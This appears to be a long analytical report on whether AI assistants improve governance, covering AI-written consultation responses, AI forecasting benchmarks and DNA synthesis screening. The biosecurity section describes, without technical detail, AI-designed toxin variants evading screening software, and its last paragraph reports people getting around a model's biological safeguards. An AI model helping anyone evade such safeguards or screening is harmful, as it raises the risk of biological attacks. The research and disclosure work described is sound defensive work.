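The volume figures are less dramatic than the interviews. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous peak. Single claimants filed 14,000 new employment tribunal claims in three months, 28% more than a year earlier, but the economy and employment law affect those claims too. Some of the extra complaints must be valid. People who could never afford a lawyer can now challenge a bad decision, and a council that corrects it has governed better even though its lawyers have more to read. The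 information regulator accordingly holds that a request written by AI still counts as a request.

Consultations are more vulnerable than complaints, because officials may take the number of similar responses as a sign of public feeling. Campaigns could inflate that number long before AI, as the water review shows. Officials can recognise a template and count it separately, as the commission did with one campaign's letters, but a language model can word every letter differently. Consult might correctly sort a thousand such letters under one theme and still give the impression that a thousand people had independently raised the same point.

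Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School, suggests allowing each citizen one submission. This would require some check on identity, which might discourage people who fear reprisals, but it would limit the ability of a foreign state or a wealthy developer to send submissions from invented residents. He regards tools that only triage and summarise the large volume of submissions as "patchwork solutions".

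### Faster text or better policy?

The published evaluations do not show that assistants have led to better policy. The two evaluations of Consult compare its themes with people's themes, and neither follows the resulting policy. Fourie and colleagues offer principles for responsible use but no data on results. *AI is changing the policy cycle. Are policymakers ready?*, an article promoting a training course from the United Nations information centre UNRIC, claims that modelling the likely outcomes of different choices could "help take some of the politics out of policy choice", but gives no case where this happened. Better predictions can settle a dispute about what a policy will do, but a choice between protecting a capital and protecting three small towns also depends on whose losses matter most.

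Advocates' better argument starts from how badly governments already make policy. Laura Gilbert used to run the Incubator for AI, so she has an interest in the success of tools like Consult, but she also saw policymaking from the inside. In *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), she recalls watching "four blokes from the same school" devise policies overnight in Downing Street with pizza and beer. She blames almost every failure on nobody asking the questions that would have exposed the flaws. An AI assistant can ask those questions at any hour, without risking a career by doing so.

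Her main example fits this diagnosis poorly. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice launched a £3.7 billion reform of probation, the supervision of offenders outside prison. It paid private companies by results, although reoffending data took two years to arrive and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The average number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. But probation staff had objected, and the ministry went ahead without a pilot. Ministers would have ignored the same objections from an AI assistant.

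Gilbert's other example is more favourable to AI. In 2022 the ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", apparently without consulting decades of research on how labels affect people who are trying to give up crime. Gilbert acknowledges finding no clean causal study showing that using the word reduces reoffending. Still, an assistant could have summarised the research, including its limits, in a few minutes. The summary might have led ministers to reconsider if they were unaware of the research, but it would have been less useful if they mainly wanted to look tough.

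Critics worry more about who gains power. Dunn argues that Britain is handing influence over its decisions to models built in the United States and China, which are designed to produce answers that users will accept. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School, points out that if a government depends on a model, an outage, a sudden change to the model or pressure from its supplier could alter decisions. These fears are reasonable and would apply even if the models gave excellent advice. But Dunn's evidence that AI is already shifting decisions comes largely from anonymous interviews, and he struggles as much as the advocates to name a decision that would have gone differently without it. Departments could give both sides better evidence by keeping the prompts, answers and successive drafts for a sample of important policies.

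## AI forecasts, their accuracy and their use in decisions

Most policies depend on a guess about the future, such as how often a river will flood or whether a neighbouring country will invade. Statisticians can extrapolate when there are plenty of past cases. In judgmental forecasting, a person or an AI system instead estimates a probability by weighing news, history and expert opinion. Forethought described a hypothetical service that would give anybody probabilities as accurate as a superforecaster's, and by the summer of 2026 several start-ups were selling something close to it. Forecasting is therefore a good test of what governments do once AI nearly matches the best people.

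### How to score a probability

An 80% forecast isn't wrong just because the event fails to happen, so researchers judge forecasters over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a flood this winter at 80%:

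The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the river floods and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

Lower scores are better, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score by giving the probability they actually believe. If the real chance of a flood is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.25, the same as for answering 50%.

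The average Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are, since anyone can score near zero on questions with obvious answers. A fair comparison requires forecasters to answer the same questions or have their scores adjusted for difficulty. ForecastBench, the main benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, adjusts for difficulty and converts the result to a "Brier Index", (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that 50 on this scale is equivalent to always giving even odds and 100 is perfect foresight.

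### How a forecasting system reaches its number

Most forecasting systems use ordinary language models, such as GPT or Claude, inside a program that divides the work into stages. The company Cassi AI had the top system on ForecastBench in July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how it works. Cassi's system breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them, then retrieves recent articles and discards the irrelevant ones. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

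Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and bots, has published the instructions it gives its own bots. Before answering, a bot must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. Metaculus also tells the bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a commercial system from the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The system used three sub-agents, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. The reasons it gave were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that 50 years of work on vaccines had failed, and that few people would use a nasal spray every day to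 prevent a mild illness. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement makes the $8 forecast plausible but doesn't show that it is accurate.

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), the choice of language model made the largest difference to a bot's performance, while a good surrounding program helped about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Prize-winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for other bots. The systems' main advantage may be that they can do laborious research quickly. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes Preseen's agent reading election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. The forecaster writes that such a system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

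### Level with the best people, more or less

Three comparisons from 2026 found AI systems close to skilled human forecasters. Each has a different weakness.

| Comparison | Human side | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | 39 superforecasters, who forecast once, in July 2024 | No significant difference from the best AI systems | People and AI mostly answered different questions |
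| Metaculus tournament, spring 2026 | 10 professional forecasters | Professionals narrowly ahead, but not significantly | Only 99 shared questions |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Anyone who entered | AI came first, second and fifth | Luck matters, and the best people may not have entered |

Half the questions in each ForecastBench round come from data series, such as share prices or counts of conflict deaths. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and cover topics such as elections. By May 2026, AI systems had matched the superforecasters on data questions. In July, Cassi's system became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, thinks market questions are often a better test of human-like skill because they require judgement about one-off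 events.

The institute uses "parity" to mean that its test did not detect a difference in accuracy between the AI systems and the superforecasters. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Such results would also be expected if there were a real difference too small for the test to detect. The institute acknowledges that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024, which grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published the results yet.

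The Metaculus tournament did not need this extrapolation, because people and bots forecast the same events in the same months. Metaculus picked its team of ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals did not answer, so no bot could make the team through luck on the shared questions. The bots finished 1.25 points behind the professionals, with a confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, they had been 20 points behind. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, people still looked stronger, because nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot.

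On September 5th an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, the Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang, working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In July, Alexander reported that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that season, a forecast that earned a Brier score of 0.72. But the cup has only about fifty questions, all of which resolve within months, so a forecaster can win with modest skill and a lot of luck.

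Progress was quicker than many forecasters expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028 and the median expert thought 2030. Whether AI is now slightly ahead or slightly behind matters little for governance, because an official can already get a forecast in minutes that is about as good as one that used to require a team of rare specialists, at least on short-term questions.

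### Whether the comparison was fair

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work to governments and companies, so it has a commercial reason to resist claims that AI forecasts as well as they do, but it also knows well how superforecasters work. Its paper *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their method. Research on the original superforecasters found that teams consistently beat individuals.

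It also objects to the questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. An AI system can answer these largely by looking up sports or climate data. Good Judgment takes its questions from decision-makers, who tend to ask about new political situations for which there is little data. ForecastBench's questions also all have yes-or-no answers, while many clients want a range of outcomes with reasons.

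However, some features of the comparison favour people. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, and a group's median is usually more accurate than a typical member. A reader made this point in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update, and suggested comparing one model with one person or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. Cassi uses several models, so comparing it with the superforecasters' median is closer to the second option.

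The objection about question choice matters more for this report. If AI equals superforecasters on World Cup goals but not on whether a ceasefire will hold, its average score will make it look more useful to a foreign ministry than it is. The Metaculus tournament partly addresses this objection, because its questions covered geopolitics, elections, health and nuclear risk as well as business and sport. But its 99 shared questions are too few to show how the bots did on each subject, and many of those subjects produce few events within four months.

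### Could the systems be copying the market?

ForecastBench market questions include the market's probability from ten days before forecasts are due, so an entrant could do quite well by copying it. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated 0.994 with the market prices in its questions. It also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market and, according to its output, had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

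Good Judgment's claim that superforecasters do better has weaker support under the same test. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, they were 100% sure of a cut, while the market probability was in the low 90s. One correct forecast can't show that such confidence is wise. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improved their Brier score by 0.0064, but would have worsened it by about 0.15 if the Fed had not cut.

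*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to examine copying across the whole benchmark. Of 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

The correction is necessary because some entries will look good by luck. Dominus estimated that about 90 entries could plausibly have had no real advantage or disadvantage. The test would wrongly show 2.5% of such entries, or about two, beating the market. It showed two entries beating the market, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median.

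The superforecasters failed the corrected test too, so this result gives little support to scepticism about AI. There is also a reasonable case for using the uncorrected p-values, which are 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Other people had singled out both weeks before the analysis, so Dominus did not find them by searching through 527 entries for winners.

The test compares entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer than the one in the question and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so an entry could lose to it and still beat the price it was shown. Copying the older price would have earned about 70.9 on the Brier Index, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 did better than copying the older price, though some of those will have been lucky.

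Markets are also hard to improve on. Half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If the price is 97% and the event happens, a forecast of 100% improves on the market's Brier score by only 0.0009.

Other evidence on whether AI forecasts add information to market prices is mixed, and much of it comes from interested parties. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one specialised system, found that combining the system's forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. The forecasting firm Vaticinus reached nearly the opposite conclusion about general-purpose models in a preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). Both could be right, since the first tested a system built for forecasting. One of Preseen's developers also turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction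 market Kalshi, which would be hard to do by copying prices, although people who lose money with their bots rarely tell journalists about it.

Most questions a ministry faces have no market price, so the most important figures for a government may be those for AI forecasts made without one. ForecastBench runs its own basic models both with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than always answering 50%. Specialised systems that can search for news should do much better than that, but a high score on questions that have a market price doesn't show how well a system would answer questions without one.

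### Harder questions

Accuracy on short-term questions also may not carry over to a crisis. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but might suddenly collapse or change course, such as prices in a financial bubble or cases in an epidemic. In a related analysis using a computer game, a model estimated values that a civilization's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, the treasury fell below them about half the time. A model that confidently extends a trend will be right for most of a boom but badly wrong at the end, when a government most needs a warning.

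*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent news improved their forecasting accuracy in some subjects and reduced it in others. Models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events, or departed from the question's exact definition.

Forecasts of AI itself have been particularly poor. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that both human and AI superforecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. That summer, they estimated only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in 2026. These problems are famous open questions, including the Riemann Hypothesis. The forecasting errors matter here because the bottleneck claim is largely about AI risk. They may be less independent than they look, since a single surprise about the pace of AI would make many forecasts wrong at once.

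Nobody knows yet how well AI forecasts over decades, because no system has existed long enough to be tested. Accuracy may also have a ceiling. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that fears of near-term superintelligence are overblown, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because these events depend so much on chance. If they are right, a foreign minister would learn little more about next year's elections from a far more intelligent system than from today's systems. The more intelligent system could still be much better at working out what her own choices would change.

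### What happens if we do X

A minister deciding whether to build a flood wall or pumps usually needs to know what would happen under each option, so that she can compare them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of forecast, where Y is an outcome and X is something that might happen first.

- P(Y) is the chance of Y, such as a flood in a certain town.
- P(Y | X) is the chance of Y if X turns out to be true, such as a flood in a town that has a wall. This is a conditional forecast.
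- P(Y | do(X)) is the chance of Y if somebody makes X true, such as a flood if the minister orders a wall. This is a causal forecast.

Conditional and causal forecasts can point in opposite directions. Suppose a wall halves any town's risk of flooding, but governments mostly build walls in high-risk towns. Towns with walls could then still flood more often than towns without them, even though the walls reduce the risk.

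| Towns | With a wall | Without a wall |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 24 of 80 flood (30%) | 12 of 20 flood (60%) |
| Low risk | 1 of 20 floods (5%) | 8 of 80 flood (10%) |
| All | 25 of 100 flood (25%) | 20 of 100 flood (20%) |

Towns with flood walls flood more often than towns without them, so a perfectly accurate conditional forecast would give towns with walls a higher chance of flooding. A minister who mistook it for a causal forecast would stop building walls that work. This problem is common in policy because governments tend to act where they expect trouble.

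The remedy is to compare towns in the table that face the same risk. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is essentially a combination of conditional ones that takes account of the other factors. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but an AI system could with somewhat more computing time. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters. At least one company tries something similar, according to Alexander, but nobody has studied how well it works. Customers can already buy such forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a separate function for choices that the user controls.

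Testing these forecasts is difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-run civilizations trade, expand and fight. Researchers save a game, make one change, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and run the altered copy. In small trials by Lee and colleagues, all nine models forecast the altered games more accurately when given information about the change.

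Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger version with eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Most did better than chance at predicting whether a change would raise or lower some quantity. They did badly at predicting by how much. The main score was

1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the actual effects).

A model that always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change raises production by 10 units and the model predicts an increase of 25, its error is 15 and its score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main setting, so they would have scored higher by always predicting no effect.

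Li and colleagues also tested placebos, changes that should have little or no effect on the outcome being forecast. Models shifted their forecasts as much for placebos as for real changes. If this carries over to real policy, an official who asks about a useless scheme will probably get a forecast that it will achieve something. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, scoring +0.13, when it had a manual of the game's rules and patterns, along with tools to apply them. No such manual exists for a real economy, and Freeciv is far simpler than one, so the size of these errors is a poor guide to the size of errors about real policies.

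The limited evidence from real questions points the same way. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A year later, its researchers believed AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. They expected better measurements within months.

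Researchers can also test forecasts against real policies if they estimate what would have happened without those policies. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for five policy changes on the Chinese social network Weibo. It gives models and twelve people the same data from before each change. Governments could provide better tests by introducing policies in randomly chosen regions first.

### Who used the forecasts

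Published evidence of governments using AI forecasts is scarce. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that the British start-up Mantic "has also worked for the British government". The article does not identify the department, the questions or what officials did with the answers. It gives more detail about other customers, such as a large American company that wants to know how regulation is likely to change. A founder of Preseen said hedge funds are the quickest buyers because they can act fast on anything that might make money.

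Fortune (2024) reported an earlier claim about Rhombus Power, a contractor that was working for a client in the American government. Four months before Russian forces launched their full-scale attack on Ukraine, the company's generative AI had supposedly put the chance of an invasion at 80%. If true, the warning was valuable, but the report doesn't name the client or anything it did differently as a result. One correct prediction is also weak evidence of accuracy without a list of the company's other predictions, because a system that constantly forecast invasions would have forecast this one too.

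Other sources describe government use mainly as a future possibility. An article on the British civil service's Government Analysis Function site outlines three possible futures for government analysts, including one in which AI predicts policy outcomes for ministers. The newsletter article *LLMs to Fill the Void*, a weak source on what secret agencies do, argues that American intelligence agencies have made their data collection more efficient but have largely failed to do the same for forecasting. None of these sources names a decision that an AI forecast changed, let alone improved. Some such decisions may be secret, but secrecy would not explain the lack of examples from transport, housing or health.

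Human superforecasters had the same trouble long before AI could compete with them, partly because their forecasts were slow and expensive. A forecast from a team can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, and the client must first agree on an exact question. Institutions therefore used superforecasters only for a few very important questions, and the staff who commissioned the forecasts then had to persuade colleagues who had never heard of superforecasters to take the answers seriously. AI has removed most of the expense and delay. FutureSearch charges a few dollars and answers in about ten minutes.

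A lone probability is also hard to use. Telling the Future points out that people making a decision need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so, and need to compare many alternatives. The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, observes that a policy official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. It ran a competition in which entrants turned forecasts about AI into four-page policy papers. AI systems could help decision-makers more than human teams did, because an official can ask follow-up questions without paying for another week's work. But most of those questions will be about what happens if the government does something, and the systems are weakest at answering that kind of question.

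Even a clear forecast often leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose that evacuating a district costs £2 million and would avoid £10 million of losses if a flood came. Evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 20%. A more accurate forecast that moves the estimate from 60% to 45%, or from 12% to 6%, does not change the decision. One that moves it from 25% to 15% means the district should not be evacuated, which saves £2 million most of the time. Forecasts are therefore most useful for close decisions, and a department that wanted to benefit from them would start by listing the decisions it was unsure about. Even then, officials may have little incentive to act on what they learn.

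Some evidence suggests that people do take AI advice into account when forecasting. In *AI-augmented predictions*, a preregistered study, 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an assistant to consult. Those with a modern assistant made more accurate forecasts than those with an older model that gave no numerical predictions, even when researchers had designed the modern assistant to be overconfident and neglect base rates. This result is more encouraging than that of Bean and colleagues' medical trial, in which people with assistants did worse than the control group. But the participants had no party, budget or earlier promise to defend, as officials often do.

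Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. People in his movement had recently put a great deal of money and effort into getting such a treaty, and he neither gave up nor lost hope. He decided that the question was probably too unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate, and admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they conflicted with his views. His reasoning may well be correct. A valuable enough goal can also be worth pursuing when success is unlikely, and he needed to know how much the campaign raised the chance of a treaty. But a minister can give the same reasons for ignoring any forecast she dislikes, and AI systems do not yet have a record on such questions that would show her to be wrong.

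## AI in defence against biological threats

A dangerous outbreak can begin naturally, through a laboratory accident or through a deliberate attack. Governments and companies try to prevent attacks by keeping dangerous biological material away from people who would misuse it. If an outbreak starts anyway, doctors have to notice it, researchers have to develop vaccines and drugs, and health workers have to reach and treat the sick. Biology should be a favourable test of whether AI assistants improved governance and coordination, because hardly anybody wants a pandemic. If they did not help here, a lack of shared goals is a less likely explanation than it would be for an arms treaty.

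Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* distinguishes general models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, from specialised biological design tools, which predict the shape of a protein or design a new one. The premise is mainly about general models. A protein-design program carries out a calculation for whoever runs it, so its successes are little evidence of what people gain from an assistant aligned with them. The distinction is blurring because agents built on general models can now operate the specialised tools.

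### How a DNA supplier checks an order

Biologists who need a gene often order it from a company that makes DNA. Some genes carry the instructions for proteins that are toxins or parts of viruses, so the supplier is one of the last places where someone can stop a dangerous design from being made.

Gammack's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the usual screening procedure from the point of view of a company that sells synthetic DNA. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

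The software looks for similarity to known threats, which is only a proxy for danger. Plagiarism checkers have the same weakness, since they recognise copied sentences but may miss the same idea in different words.

### A weakness and a patch

In the autumn of 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that freely available AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software would miss them. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* traces the research to that concern. The first internal study is dated October 2023, and *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported the main results in *Science* two years later.

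Researchers used open-source design software to generate variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through the screening tools that DNA suppliers use. The tools did not consistently catch the more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The researchers worked entirely in computer simulation and did not make the toxins, so the study did not establish that the variants would have been harmful.

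The makers of the tools then patched them. The patched tools flagged, on average, about 97% of the variants that the researchers' software rated most likely to still work. Because those ratings were predictions, the share of working toxins that the tools would actually catch could be higher or lower.

The researchers told those who could fix the flaw before telling the public, much as computer-security specialists do with a flaw in a web browser. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work, after which DNA companies around the world received the patch. The Tech (2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because the description was too vague for others to reproduce. To resolve this, a non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, was allowed to hold the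 sensitive details and decide who could see how much, an arrangement under which *Science* had never published a paper before.

This is one of the better-documented cases of AI helping to reduce a large risk, with evidence for four of the five links. The design software was capable, the right people had it and used it, and so suppliers' computers now flag orders that they would previously have passed. The fifth link cannot be observed, because a supplier that stops a dangerous order cannot know what the customer would have done with the DNA.

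AI also created the weakness. The patch still counts as a gain under the comparison set out earlier, with a world that has the same dangers but not the help. But the help was narrow. The design software supplied thousands of test cases, while people identified the problem, persuaded competing companies to cooperate and wrote the fixes. There is no report of a general assistant being involved.

### How long the patch will last

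Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested the patched software on a harder problem, recognising short pieces of the redesigned sequences. They scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines correct flags with false alarms:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FN are the numbers of hazardous sequences the tool flags and misses. TN and FP are the numbers of harmless sequences it passes and flags. A perfect tool scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. Suppose a tool screens 100 hazardous and 100 harmless sequences. If it classifies 90 of each correctly, it scores (90 × 90 − 10 × 10) ÷ 10,000 = 0.8. If it classifies 75 of each correctly, it scores 0.5.

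Two of the four tools worked reliably on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many hazardous pieces and the other raised too many false alarms. Upgraded versions of both did better. Scores at 50 nucleotides still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a supplier's security depends considerably on which software it has bought.

False alarms matter because even with better software, someone still has to read the flags and telephone the customer. If a supplier received 100,000 orders, five of them dangerous, a tool that correctly classified 90% of each kind would flag four or five dangerous orders and about 10,000 harmless ones. Ordinary orders should cause fewer false alarms than that, because the harmless sequences in the study were redesigned proteins chosen to make the test difficult.

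In the longer term, screening by similarity will stop working if AI design tools improve enough to produce proteins that function like known toxins but hardly resemble them. Wittmann and colleagues find that current tools are largely unable to do this, and laboratory tests with harmless proteins gave some further reassurance. The obvious replacement is software that predicts what a sequence does. Several groups have started developing it, but none of it is ready for use.

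However, Joshua Monrad and his colleagues at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that AI agents may already have made many screening procedures inadequate unless they are patched further. They say they would adapt their plans if screening became less robust than they had hoped, even if that meant giving lower priority to measures they have long championed. *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, in the Hindustan Times, points out that screening software needs regular updates and that somebody has to pay for them.

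### From an honour system to a national policy

A patch to screening software helps only if suppliers screen their orders. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed its screening rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The deadline for the replacement passed that August. In June 2026 Microsoft still described most screening as voluntary and unevenly applied.

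DNA manufacturers had a coordination problem over screening. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. Gammack points out that a competitor that skips the checks may win that customer. Each responsible company would therefore be better off if the law required all of them to screen. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June 2026 in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers asked Congress for such a law.

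Meanwhile, the old framework continued to cause confusion. Its stricter screening standard was due to take effect on 13 October 2026, requiring suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they are on no official list. Eleven days beforehand, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

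The replacement U.S. DNA screening policy came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, sets out its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
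| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof that screening works | Mostly suppliers' own statements | Tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Benchtop machines that make DNA in a laboratory | Rules on their sale | New machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use |
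| Suspicious orders | Suppliers asked to report them | Screening services also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can immediately lose federal funding and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The government will phase in these requirements, which take full effect in October 2027.

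A faster technical fix doesn't necessarily bring faster protection. The software makers found and patched a subtle technical flaw in under a year, while the government took eighteen months to produce a policy after Trump's order, and full enforcement will follow eleven months later. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a rule that can end a scientist's career needs more consultation than a software update.

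### What AI had to do with the policy

AI was one reason for the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) says that the policy takes account of how AI and biology are converging. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum to agreement between the parties on national security, support from industry and a series of biosecurity incidents. On this account, AI contributed mainly as a danger that prompted officials to act.

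The screening study probably helped by giving supporters of the policy a vivid example of a weakness and evidence that industry could repair it. But it cannot be the main cause, because the 2024 framework and the 2025 order both came before the paper, although officials may have heard the results privately. There is also no sign that an assistant changed the policy's terms.

### The gaps that remain

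Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. A supplier with both federal and private customers may well screen everyone, because running two systems is inconvenient, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Under the policy, agencies should encourage screening of all orders but have no means of enforcing it. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would go further, and NTI wants legislators to merge them into a law that covers every supplier. Until such a law passes, a future president can revise the policy without congressional approval.

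王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports reactions that Science collected from biosecurity researchers. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but objected to its vague wording and its exemption for very short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it leaves out benchtop machines already in use and applies only in the United States. Hopkins was more hopeful about other countries, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt the American rules.

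Very few of these gaps exist because nobody knows how to close them. Monrad and his colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers worldwide to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They consider secure benchtop machines necessary for that plan, but to their knowledge, nobody works on securing them full-time. An assistant could help whoever took the job, and might make one person as productive as several. Alignment would not create or fund the job, which counts against the view that separate work on other risks can wait.

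### How much AI adds to the threat

General assistants that help biodefence researchers could also help attackers, unless their safeguards prevent it. The best experimental evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial that Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 and published in 2026. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together served as a proxy for the skills needed to work with viruses. One group could use language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet.

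About 5% of participants with language models (four people) completed the core set of tasks, against about 7% of those without (five people). The difference on this measure, the trial's primary endpoint, was not significant. But even if AI had doubled the success rate from 7% to 14%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect less than a third of the time. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though those differences were not significant either.

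A common explanation for such results is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can hardly put into words. But SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Better models could correct that part of the problem even if users gained no practical skill, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

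Trained scientists are a concern as well as beginners. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some people had got around its biological safeguards, including its regional access blocks. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant any harm. Trained scientists can judge and correct a model's advice, so they may gain more from it than the novices in the trial did. Even for them, a design on a computer may not work when someone makes it.

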